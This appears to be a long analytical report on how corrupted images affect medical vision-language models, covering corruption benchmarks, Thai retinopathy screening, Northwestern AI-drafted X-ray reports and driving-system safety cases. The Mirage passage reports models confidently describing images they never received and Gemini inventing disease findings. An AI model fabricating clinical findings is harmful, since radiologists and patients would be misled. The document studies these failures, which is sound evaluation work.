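Imam and colleagues took five public sets of images: blood cells under a microscope, mammograms, chest X-rays, fundus photographs (of the back of the eye), and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. They applied seven corruptions to each set at five severities, producing 175 corrupted test sets. The corruptions are two kinds of random noise, motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation, and changes in brightness and contrast. The benchmark's rules allow training only on clean images.

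Imam and colleagues also used five image sets from an earlier benchmark, *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024). *MedMNIST-C* covers 12 image sets and nine types of imaging, with corruptions chosen to suit each type, such as air bubbles on microscope slides. Their results list the same seven corruptions for every set. This makes the sets easier to compare, but it also applies zoom blur to chest X-rays, which *MedMNIST-C* uses only on photographs of skin.

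The five models are CLIP, three related medical models (MedCLIP, BioMedCLIP and UniMedCLIP), and RobustMedCLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million ordinary captioned pictures, and Imam and colleagues adapted RobustMedCLIP from BioMedCLIP. The paper calls all five vision-language models, but none writes text. Each converts the image and every possible label into vectors, then picks the label whose vector is most similar to the image's.

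The error measure is ImageNet-C's mean corruption error, which averages the ratios of a model's error rate to a baseline's, with CLIP replacing AlexNet as the baseline. On blood-cell images with zoom blur, for example, RobustMedCLIP gets 35.9% wrong and CLIP gets 82.8% wrong, a ratio of 43.3%.

The table shows percentage accuracy on MediMeta-C, with the corrupted scores averaged over all corruptions and severities. The last column is RobustMedCLIP's mean corruption error, where 100 would match CLIP and lower is better.

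| Images (number of labels) | CLIP, clean | CLIP, corrupted | RobustMedCLIP, clean | RobustMedCLIP, corrupted | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (8) | 17.8 | 18.4 | 80.1 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Mammograms (2) | 41.1 | 42.2 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Chest X-rays (3) | 37.5 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 78.0 |
| Fundus photographs (2) | 78.3 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 71.6 | 134.1 |
| Retinal OCT (4) | 24.3 | 24.9 | 67.7 | 48.2 | 69.0 |

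Corruption lowers RobustMedCLIP's accuracy on blood cells by 37 points, but the model remains more than twice as accurate as CLIP, whose accuracy doesn't fall because it could barely do the task on clean images. The comparison favours RobustMedCLIP because Imam and colleagues trained it on a tenth of the clean training images for these same tasks, including about 1,200 labelled blood cells, while the other models had no such training. More training data didn't always improve accuracy on corrupted images. Going from 7% to 10% of the training images raised accuracy on clean blood cells from 73.3% to 80.1%, but accuracy on corrupted ones fell from 44.8% to 42.7%.

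Accuracy also varies widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. RobustMedCLIP labels 67.6% of blood cells correctly when the brightness of the image has changed, but only 19.1% under impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image.

### When one label is enough

RobustMedCLIP's mammogram score hardly changes under corruption, but this is probably because the model can't tell benign mammograms from malignant ones. UniMedCLIP scores exactly 39.57% on the clean images and under every corruption, so it almost certainly gives all 326 images the same label. Always giving the other label would score 60.43%. RobustMedCLIP scores 60.74% on clean images, which is one more correct image.

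The fundus photographs have the same problem. BioMedCLIP scores 20.94% under nearly every condition, which implies that always giving the opposite label would score 79.06%. RobustMedCLIP beats that score by two images out of 640 on clean images and falls well below it on corrupted ones. A tendency to give every image the same label explains most of these flat scores better than Imam and colleagues' suggestion that anatomical context makes fundus images resilient to distortion.

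On the breast ultrasound images from MedMNIST-C, this behavior affects the ranking. UniMedCLIP scores 73.08% in every condition and has the lowest mean corruption error of the five models, 64.7 against 78.7 for RobustMedCLIP. The most robust model by this measure seems to ignore the image, and if the label it always gives is "benign", it misses every cancer.

Di Salvo and colleagues had guarded against this by using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each label, so a constant answer scores 50% when there are two labels. They also tested networks trained for each image set. These networks did better than chance on clean images, and their balanced accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points under corruption.

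Imam and colleagues conclude that existing medical models degrade severely. MedCLIP's accuracy does fall from 80.1% to 53.4% on the MedMNIST-C chest X-rays. On MediMeta-C, however, the four models without the extra training lose at most 2.4 points on any image set, except that MedCLIP loses 7.4 on retinal OCT. Most of them scored so low on clean images that corruption made little difference.

### A right label and a missing finding

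For the chest X-rays in MediMeta-C, a model chooses between "normal", "bacteria" and "virus". This doesn't test whether it can describe each abnormality, give its location and size, indicate how certain the finding is, or compare it with earlier scans, all of which an assistant that drafts reports for a radiologist has to do.

In an invented example, a 66-year-old has bacterial pneumonia, visible as a white patch 8 cm across at the base of the right lung. An 8 mm nodule near the top of the left lung wasn't there two years ago and might be an early cancer. The image is 224 pixels wide, the size used in MedMNIST-C, and covers 36 cm, so each pixel covers about 1.6 mm. The patch is 50 pixels wide and the nodule is 5.

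Suppose the patient moves, blurring the image sideways over 15 pixels. The middle of the patch looks the same, because the blur averages each pixel there with others from the patch. The nodule's brightness spreads over three times its width, so its contrast with the surrounding lung falls to about a third. A model could easily label both versions "bacteria" and be correct both times. But the draft from the clean image would mention a new nodule and recommend a CT scan, while the draft from the blurred one might mention only the pneumonia.

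Blur can also make an unchanged nodule seem to have grown since an earlier, sharp scan. If the nodule is still faintly visible, it appears as a smear about 3 cm long.

Scoring by label can also overstate the harm a corruption does. If blur changes the label from "bacteria" to "virus", the test counts an error. But a draft that described the patch correctly and left blood tests to determine its cause might be just as useful as it was without the blur.

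### Models that write answers

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and medical models including Google's MedGemma. They selected 100 normal and 100 diseased images for each of three scan types (brain MRI, retinal OCT and chest X-ray) and asked the models whether each image was normal or diseased. They added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation at two levels, a weak one that left the image interpretable and a strong one meant to make it unusable.

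Average accuracy on the original images was only 60% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The weak artefacts reduced it by 3.3% for MRI, 9.1% for OCT and 10.5% for X-rays, in relative terms. These averages include Llama 3.2, which classified most images as diseased, and MedGemma, which classified most of them as normal. BiomedCLIP's result on X-rays is more informative because its accuracy was high to begin with, at 76.0%, and fell to 46.6% when the images contained weak noise.

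Some scores went up. Cropping the MRI scans raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.3%, perhaps because the crop removed empty background around the brain. With 200 images per test, each accuracy score has a margin of error of around six points, so some of the smaller changes in either direction may be due to chance.

The wording of the prompt could matter more than the quality of the image. On chest X-rays with weak motion artefacts, GPT-4o identified 80.9% of the diseased cases when it had to answer in a fixed format, but 33.1% when prompted to reason step by step. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to refusals, which they counted as wrong answers. They acknowledge that refusing may be responsible behaviour, and in a clinic a refusal would send the image to a person.

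*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several tasks using 40 corruptions, 28 of them specific to a type of imaging, such as the bright streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans. MedGemma lost only 3.1 points on multiple-choice questions. When it had to draw a box around a named structure, its accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and MedGemma-1.5's fell from 69.2% to 29.0%.

Drafting a report requires locating findings, so the box task is the closer match, and MedGemma is fragile on that task. The two tasks can't be compared cleanly, because Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the models for drawing boxes but not for answering questions, and the questions came from a different set. They attribute the lost robustness to the fine-tuning. Drawing a box may also require finer detail than choosing an answer. Testing the fine-tuned model on the questions as well would help separate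 these explanations.

Caption scores fell by less than 7%, which made captions seem the most robust of all, but the scores don't measure whether the clinical content survived. The main measure, BLEU, counts the words and short phrases that a caption shares with a reference caption. Leaving out "no" before "fracture", or a small nodule from a long description, would barely change the score. This matters because captions are the closest thing in the study to a drafted report.

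Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy on the clean questions, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points under corruption. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points. A hospital that chose between them based on clean images would have picked the model that did worse on corrupted images. Some of Gemini's lost points may be refusals rather than wrong answers, but the published results don't separate the two.

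### Recognising a bad image

A model that recognised unusable images could ask for a new scan. Cheng and colleagues found that models rarely flagged images with strong artefacts, even though these were supposed to make diagnosis impossible. On average, they flagged 19.4% of the MRI scans, 12.8% of the OCT scans and 11.5% of the X-rays. These averages slightly understate the models' performance, since the strong artefacts include rotation, and a radiologist can turn a rotated scan the right way up. Some of the variation also came from the answer format rather than the images. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of very noisy MRI scans when it could answer freely and 5.1% when it had to use a fixed format.

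In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) reused MediMeta-C and asked 16 models directly to rate image quality from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the ratings by 20.6% on average, while changes in brightness lowered them by 0.8%. The small effect of brightness may be reasonable, because a brighter image can still be readable. Some models rated corrupted mammograms up to 31% higher than clean ones, which is harder to justify.

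The ratings also depended on irrelevant text. Saying that a clean image came from a world-class institution raised its rating by 17.2% on average, and saying that it came from an old device lowered it by 14.7%. A sentence about the equipment affected the rating nearly as much as pixelation did. If a hospital used such ratings to decide which scans to repeat, it could accept a bad image because the accompanying text named a prestigious institution.

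*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with 40 models and 24,894 questions. Three radiologists set two severities for each corruption, one that left the diagnostic features intact and one that made diagnosis difficult but still possible. A lower score therefore means that the model failed on images a radiologist could still use. Accuracy fell as severity rose, but the models' confidence stayed high.

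Liu and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question several times and checking how often the answers agreed. They interpret the result as showing that a model doesn't detect its own declining ability. A model that answers mostly from the wording of the question would produce the same pattern, since the wording doesn't change when the image gets worse. The radiologists removed questions that seemed answerable from the text alone, but people are not good at spotting such questions.

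### The same questions without the image

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a direct medical equivalent of DriveBench's blacked-out image test, using open models and six sets of medical multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 62.6% with everything supplied, 54.0% without the image, and still 29.7% with only the answer options. One clue in the options is that the correct one is often longer or more specific than the others. Editing the options to remove that difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 points.

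More capable models have the same problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without any images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and more on the medical benchmarks than on the general ones. Chance explains part of this, since a model that normally scores 80% on four-option questions would keep nearly a third of its score by guessing at random.

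Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public part of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. Luck can't explain how well it did on held-out questions, where it beat every image-reading model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This changes the meaning of a small drop under corruption. A useful measure is the share of the image's contribution that the corruption removes:

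share lost = (clean score − corrupted score) / (clean score − score without image)

In Wang and colleagues' results, the images add only 8.7 points to accuracy. A corruption that lowered the score by 3 points would look mild, but it would remove about a third of what the images add. If a model lost all 8.7 points, its accuracy would still be 54%, and a reader who saw only the scores before and after corruption might call it fairly robust. Cui and colleagues report no scores without images, so we can't tell whether MedGemma's loss of 3.1 points on questions is slight or serious.

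The formula assumes that a corrupted image is at worst useless, but an image can also mislead, as BiomedCLIP's noisy X-rays seem to have done when its accuracy fell below chance. The share lost can then exceed 100%. Refusals can also distort the result. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, a 2025 stress test of medical benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images, far below the 20% expected from guessing, because it usually declined to answer. Using that score in the formula would make the images seem far more important than they are. Instructions can affect the score too. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that there was no image and asked it to guess.

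Not every medical test has this weakness. *MedRealMM* (2026) uses real online consultations from China, including pictures sent by patients. Adding the pictures raised the scores of leading general models by 14 to 20 points, in some cases nearly doubling them. A corruption test built on these cases could therefore detect a much larger drop in scores. Wang and colleagues also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which accuracy without the image is 5.2%. That is well below chance, so the selection probably favoured questions that models get wrong without the image, and other models may score higher.

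A model isn't always wrong to use text. A doctor who reads that a patient has a fever and a cough should look harder for pneumonia, and so should an assistant. But the radiologist wants to know what the scan adds to the history. If a blurred X-ray makes a model rely on the history instead, it may report pneumonia because the referral mentioned a cough, and its draft report will look like independent confirmation.

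Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images without supplying them, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked for diagnoses, Gemini-3-Pro invented findings that were skewed towards disease, including melanoma and heart attacks. In a clinic, a failed upload could therefore lead a model to write a fluent report on a scan it never received.

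### Synthetic faults and real ones

Random noise and blur only roughly imitate the faults in medical scans. When an MRI patient moves, for example, the scan can contain faint repeated copies of the anatomy, which ordinary motion blur doesn't reproduce. When Cui and colleagues tested models that outline organs and tumours, nine of the 15 most damaging corruptions were specific to medical imaging. But for question answering, ordinary blur did the most damage, so generic corruptions aren't always milder.

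Real faults also tend to occur together, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge their synthetic images don't capture. So they added fundus photographs with real defects from a collection covering 147 Chinese hospitals. Most models did worse on the poor photographs than on the good ones, and MedGemma's accuracy fell by 41%. But the good and poor photographs show different eyes, so some of the poor ones may have been harder cases regardless of image quality.

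Poor images are more common among some patients than others. When patients are too ill to stand, staff often X-ray them in bed with a portable machine, and breathless patients find it hard to keep still. Image quality is therefore linked to illness, and a model might learn to treat a poor image as a sign of disease. Software that corrupts healthy and diseased images alike breaks that link. Cheng and colleagues also broke it by selecting equal numbers of healthy and diseased eyes at each level of quality. Some faults are also more common in hospitals with older equipment or less experienced staff.

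These tests are still worth running because they need no new patients, cost little, and can be repeated on every new version of a model. The corruptions can also help with training. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a small network on corrupted images and raised its average AUC on the corrupted test sets from 84.1 to 93.3 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). Most of that gain depended on training with the same kinds of corruption that appeared in the test. When they left the tested kind out of training, the gain was 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 from a standard method that uses no medical knowledge.

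A large drop is also much easier to interpret than a small one. A developer would want to find faults like BiomedCLIP's failure on slightly noisy X-rays and MedGemma's misplaced boxes before either model is used in patient care, even if the software noise doesn't quite match a real detector's. The developer could then check whether real scans from the intended hospitals cause the same failures.

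## Clinical assistants in use: what field studies measure

Field studies can measure how often a hospital's own images are bad, what the staff do with them, and whether any patient is worse off. Corruption benchmarks can't measure these things. Most field studies so far, however, have measured how long the work takes and how good the reports are.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

One of the first field studies examined a Google system that screened people in Thailand for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was a specialist neural network for grading photographs of the back of the eye, with no language model. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 report in MIT Technology Review, explains that Thailand wanted the system because the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, and photographs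 that nurses sent away could take 10 weeks to be graded. The network could return a result in under 10 minutes, and its laboratory accuracy was above 90%.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 clinics. The system did not grade photographs below a set quality, to protect its accuracy. It rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because they were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

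Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures, and they resented sending away people whose eyes looked healthy to them. The system also needed an internet connection to upload each photograph, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

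Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that Google then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs together with the patient's records, instead of the system referring everyone automatically. This saved unnecessary journeys but took up specialists' time. If Thailand met its target of screening 60% of people with diabetes each year, and the system rejected a fifth of them, 540,000 people a year would need a review, or about 11 per specialist per working day. That is feasible if a review takes a couple of minutes, but not if each one requires an appointment.

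A rejection rate of a fifth doesn't mean that the system was unusually strict. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that human readers in one urban screening programme called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. In *Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy*, which covered 3,520 patients at 10 health centres, 11.6% of the images were ungradable.

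According to the study of the urban programme, clinics usually refer patients with ungradable images because about half of these patients have significant eye disease. Sometimes the disease itself spoils the image. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, even the full eye examination used as the reference failed in 40 eyes, 37 of them because the lens was badly clouded. Synthetic corruptions have no such link to disease, so they can't show how much disease a clinic would miss by discarding poor images.

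### The accuracy trial

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured a screening system's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists who checked every image detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

In these results, the system missed less disease than the specialists who were there to catch its errors. A specialist who can overrule the system could therefore overturn correct results as well as wrong ones, which complicates the use of specialists as a safety check.

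The trial's main results do not report accuracy separately for poor photographs. Staff referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, ungradable images and poor eyesight. The trial also excluded people if neither eye could be photographed. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, says important questions remain about the model's effect on care, including whether immediate results make patients more likely to attend a referral. Google has since licensed the model to partners, and Cataract & Refractive Surgery Today Global reports the company's own count of more than 600,000 screenings.

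### How a quality check moves harm

Patient attendance matters a great deal, as an example with mostly invented numbers shows. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and 200 of them have poor photographs. Of those 200 people, 40 have disease that needs treatment and 160 are healthy.

Suppose the system grades the poor photographs anyway, detecting disease in 24 of the 40 people who have it (60%) and giving false alarms to 16 of the 160 healthy people (10%). If 90% of patients told that they have signs of disease attend a specialist appointment, about 22 of the 40 sick people see a specialist. The 16 people whose disease the system misses get a false all-clear.

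If the system rejects the photographs, it gives no wrong answers about these 200 people, but it refers all of them to a specialist elsewhere. Suppose only half make the trip, because they were told only that a picture didn't work. Then 20 of the 40 sick people reach a specialist, fewer than before, and 160 healthy people were referred unnecessarily.

A rejection gets more sick people to a specialist only if

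a > s × b

where a is the share of rejected patients who attend, s is the share of disease that the system would have detected in the poor photographs, and b is the share of patients who attend after a positive result. A corruption benchmark could help to estimate s if its corruptions resembled the clinic's bad photographs. The other two values depend on distance, wages and what the nurse tells the patient.

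The clinic can also widen the patient's pupils with drops and retake the photographs. In the study with 37 clouded lenses, which used a hand-held camera, the share of patients with at least one ungradable eye fell from 31.0% to 11.4% after drops. If drops helped the Thai clinic in the same proportion, about 74 of the 200 poor photographs would still be poor. The table is based on the assumption that the system then detects 90% of the disease in the improved photographs and gives false alarms to 5% of the healthy people.

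| What the clinic does with 200 poor photographs | Sick people who reach a specialist (of 40) | Healthy people referred (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| Grades them anyway | 22 | 16 |
| Rejects them and refers everyone | 20 | 160 |
| Uses drops, retakes them, then refers the rest | 28 | 64 |

Retaking the images gives the best result, but 200 people have to spend extra time in the clinic and have blurred vision for some hours. The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that drops help sick and healthy eyes equally, and drops can't clear a clouded lens.

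Wrong answers and refusals also cause different kinds of harm. Someone given a false all-clear has no reason to return before the next screening, whereas someone whose photograph is rejected knows that they have not been cleared. For an injured patient in an emergency department, a repeat X-ray delays treatment. A benchmark that counts refusals as wrong answers does not distinguish between these outcomes, and one that leaves refusals out does not measure the harm they cause.

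### Drafted X-ray reports at Northwestern

The most detailed evidence on drafted reports comes from Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that drafted a report for every plain X-ray within seconds. The model received the new images, an earlier X-ray for comparison, and a short text giving the reason for the examination. Radiologists could load the draft into their reporting software, edit it and sign it. They also had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently.

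The study compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using the model's drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using the model. The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. The margin of error on this 29-second saving is wide, at about 21 seconds either way. Radiologists who didn't use the model showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation.

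Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports made with drafts and 16 of the others. These counts suggest that errors did not increase greatly, but with so few corrections the true rate could have halved or doubled. Corrections also reveal only the errors somebody noticed. If a draft omitted a small nodule and the radiologist missed it too, the hospital might not find out for years.

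Huang and colleagues broke the results down by disease and body part but not by image quality. They could have made at least a rough comparison, since the model's training images included both portable and fixed X-rays, and portable ones are often worse. The peer-review sample is too small for much more than that. If a tenth of its X-rays were poor, a breakdown by quality would rest on about 40 reports written with drafts.

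Even a breakdown of many cases could mislead, because radiologists chose when to load the draft. If they skipped it whenever an X-ray looked bad, the study would contain few of the cases where image corruption matters most. Comparing the quality of X-rays reported with and without drafts once the model was available would show whether this happened.

The researchers also tested whether the drafts could be used to move urgent X-rays up the queue. Software searched each draft for an unexpected pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. It ran silently on 97,651 X-rays, and its flags were ready after a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to alert the clinical team. One patient had gone home after a large pneumothorax was missed on a first reading, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

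The software flagged 24 of the 33 urgent cases (72.7%). In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain. Faint findings like these are probably the first to disappear when image quality drops, but 33 cases are far too few to test that. If a tenth of the images were poor, that would be only about three cases.

The 72.7% may also be too high. The study treated the radiologist's final report as correct, so it didn't count a miss when both the draft and the radiologist overlooked a pneumothorax. Six of the flags that led to calls to the clinical team didn't meet the study's criteria for urgency, because information about the patient's location and earlier scans had reached the system late. Adding noise or blur to test images would not have revealed this delay.

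### Later studies

Carey's December 2025 conference report, *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, describes a follow-up at Northwestern that covered 52,230 CT scans and found that AI drafts made reporting nearly a quarter more efficient. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) also mainly measured time, with eight radiologists reading chest X-rays in an order set by software. It explicitly did not assess diagnostic accuracy.

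A Chinese study assigned radiologists at random, which removed one weakness of the first Northwestern study. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), 20 radiologists worked either as usual or with drafts from the vision-language model Janus-Pro-CXR. Junior doctors in the hospital write the first version of a report and senior doctors check and sign it, so two doctors can catch an error in a draft. For this comparison, the preprint, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), lists scores for report quality and agreement, and experts' preferences between reports, but no patient outcomes.

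### What a reader does with a wrong draft

A benchmark measures how often the model is wrong. The patient is affected by how often the signed report is wrong, which also depends on the reader:

error in final report = w × k + (1 − w) × m

Here w is the share of drafts that are wrong, k is the share of wrong drafts that the reader accepts, and m is the share of correct drafts that the reader makes wrong.

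Suppose that w is 10% on clean images and 20% on blurred ones, k is 20% and m is 2%. The final error rate then rises from 3.8% to 5.6%, because the reader corrects most of the model's additional errors. But blur affects the reader's view too. If it leads the reader to accept half of the wrong drafts, the final error rate on blurred images is 11.6%, even though the model's benchmark result is the same.

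Even an error rate of 11.6% doesn't show that the draft did harm. The draft helped if a radiologist reading the same blurred images without it would be wrong 15% of the time, and misled if that rate would be 8%. Only a comparison group working without drafts can show whether the draft helped or misled.

Field studies have not yet produced good values for k. Huang and colleagues didn't report how often radiologists caught or accepted a draft's errors, although their system logged every draft and every final report. They did measure editing, and the median was 31 word changes per 100 draft words for chest reports and 63 for other body parts. Radiologists clearly weren't just signing the drafts, but the count doesn't distinguish a preferred phrase from a corrected diagnosis. A quarter of the chest drafts had 16 or fewer changes per 100 words, and those could be the accurate drafts or the ones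 that radiologists read least carefully.

Reader studies provide some evidence that drafts help on balance. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read chest X-rays in two sessions, first without drafts and then with them. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, reports that reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and that the radiologists detected 90.8% of widened mediastinal silhouettes (a broadened shadow in the middle of the chest), up from 84.3%. The review also notes that the study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

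That gain of 6.5 points is a net figure. For every 100 patients with the finding, the drafts could have helped readers spot it in about seven more and misled them in none, or helped in 12 and misled them in five. This matters for corrupted images because, if wrong drafts often mislead readers, anything that makes drafts wrong more often, such as blur, could turn the gain into a loss.

A prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays, described in the same review, suggests how this could happen. With AI assistance, radiologists spent 10.8 seconds instead of 13.1 (18% less) on X-rays where the software found nothing, but took as long as before when it reported a finding. Reading the first group faster is sensible when the software is reliable, because most of those X-rays really are normal. But if blur hides a nodule from the software, the radiologist will tend to spend less time on an image that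 needs closer attention. The review reports only reading times for this study, so it doesn't show whether the faster readings contained more mistakes.

*"AI will cure cancer" misunderstands both AI and medicine* (2024), an essay on the website fast.ai, cites a systematic review of 74 studies that found automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer over a person, in several fields including healthcare. It is therefore reasonable to expect some over-reliance on drafts, but the finding doesn't show how often this happens when radiologists read blurred X-rays.

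### Connecting a benchmark drop to patients

A reader study with corrupted images would be the cheapest of the missing experiments. Researchers could take X-rays with a known diagnosis, prepare a clean and a degraded version of each, and pair each version with a correct draft report, a wrong one or none. Each radiologist would see only one version of each patient's X-ray. The study would measure how often readers catch wrong drafts, how often they follow them, and whether either rate changes as the image gets worse. No patient would be at risk, since the readings wouldn't guide anyone's care.

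The wrong drafts should come from the model. Errors that researchers insert by hand may be easier to catch than real ones, because a model working from a blurred image is likely to make mistakes that the blur makes plausible. Some of the images should be naturally poor, to check that readers respond the same way to blur added by software and blur caused by a patient moving.

A field study would have to record the quality of every image, including those the system rejected or staff retook, on a scale that matches the benchmark's severity levels. It would also need to randomise whether radiologists see a draft, so that they can't avoid drafts for difficult images.

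The diagnosis would have to come from something other than the signed report, such as a CT scan. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from five models with radiologists' reports for emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. CT shows many things that an X-ray misses, but patients who need both are not typical. For other patients, the diagnosis would have to come from a later scan or a follow-up visit.

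Finally, the study would have to be large. Suppose radiologists working without a draft miss an important finding on 5% of the poor X-rays that contain one, and drafts raise this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study needs about 430 such X-rays in each group. If one X-ray in ten is poor and one in twenty of those has an important finding, the study needs about 172,000 X-rays in all, seven times as many as the Northwestern comparison of reporting times. This is still achievable, because Northwestern's hospitals supplied 299,164 X-rays for the study in just over five months.

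To learn how missed findings affect patients, researchers would have to follow those patients and see whether treatment started later, whether the disease had progressed, and whether those sent for a repeat scan came back. For much of this work, nobody has started even the earlier steps. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an October 2026 review, says that studies haven't yet shown fewer errors, faster reports or better patient outcomes when language models help write ultrasound reports.

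## What driving developers and road regulators accept as evidence

A company that sells a driving system has to show that the car detects when its cameras can no longer capture the road, and that the driver or the car then reacts in time. Results from testing the model on images with simulated fog are not enough. The most detailed public example of a regulator examining this is the US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), driver-assistance software that a human driver has to supervise.

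### Studies by company employees

NVIDIA's published results for Alpamayo R1 include the 99-millisecond delay in road tests and, according to Priyadershi and Frtunikj, a 12% improvement in planning in difficult closed-loop scenarios. Neither figure shows how the model drives with a degraded camera. *Lost in Fog* measures the effect of degraded cameras, and both its authors work at NVIDIA, but it is a research paper, not evidence offered for a product. It doesn't specify a car, the conditions in which that car should work, or an acceptable amount of error.

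The tested set-up was also too slow for use in a car. Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per frame on the study's graphics processor, roughly 80 to 150 times the delay in NVIDIA's road tests. Some of that gap may come from differences in hardware and software that don't affect the model's output. But developers often speed up a model by storing its numbers less precisely or by training a smaller copy, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the robustness of such versions an open question. A developer would have to repeat the tests on the exact version installed in the car.

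Priyadershi and Frtunikj fitted a straight line to the results at four noise levels and suggest using it as a formula for assessing risk in deployment. On this line, each 10 units of noise add about 0.05 m to the average displacement error. But the error grows faster as the noise gets heavier, rising by 0.06 m between σ = 10 and σ = 30, 0.09 m between σ = 30 and σ = 50, and 0.14 m between σ = 50 and σ = 70. A developer who extended the line beyond σ = 70 would probably underestimate the error, and would still have no estimate of how many crashes it might cause.

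The individual failures may be more useful to an engineer than the formula. In one clip, heavy noise changed Alpamayo's reason from keeping its distance from the vehicle directly ahead to continuing in its lane because nothing needed attention. In the study, 21.4% of the clips failed under three or more of the eight corruptions. A developer could examine those clips to find situations the system needs to handle or avoid.

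Mammen and colleagues tested five published models and don't present any of them as part of a Mercedes car, though two of the four researchers list Mercedes-Benz as an employer. They chose models of at most 10 billion parameters because delay and computing requirements matter in a vehicle, and included Alpamayo 1.5 for its "production-oriented design". These choices make the study more relevant to production cars, but it doesn't show that any production car passed a test.

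Their fog would also be hard to relate to a real road. The software picks an opacity between 40% and 80% for each image, with no equivalent in metres of visibility. Priyadershi and Frtunikj set their light fog to about 500 m of visibility and their heavy fog to about 100 m. A carmaker that wanted its system to work down to 200 m would know that it had to handle the light fog but not the heavy fog.

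Both teams cite corruption benchmarks as earlier research. Mammen and colleagues discuss DriveBench, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj discuss the work behind RoboDriveBench. So at least some researchers at these companies know the benchmarks, whether or not their employers use the scores to decide what to sell.

### Where a corruption test fits in a safety case

Two international documents provide the main framework for deciding what evidence to accept. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise from the limits of a system's performance rather than from a fault. For example, low sun might dazzle a working camera, causing the software to miss a stopped lorry. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

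For a camera, a SOTIF analysis has to find the conditions in which such limits become dangerous. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say it should uncover systems that behave correctly in normal conditions but get worse without warning outside their operational design domain. They also argue that certification under frameworks such as ISO/PAS 8800 has to address the uncertain causal link between a model's written reason and its path. A developer therefore couldn't treat a sensible explanation as proof of a safe path.

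A safety case turns this into a set of claims, each with its own evidence. Suppose a developer states that its system works whenever visibility is at least 200 m. The developer then needs to show that:

- the planner drives safely when visibility is 200 m or more;
- a monitor recognises when visibility drops below 200 m;
- the driver takes over, or the car stops, in time.

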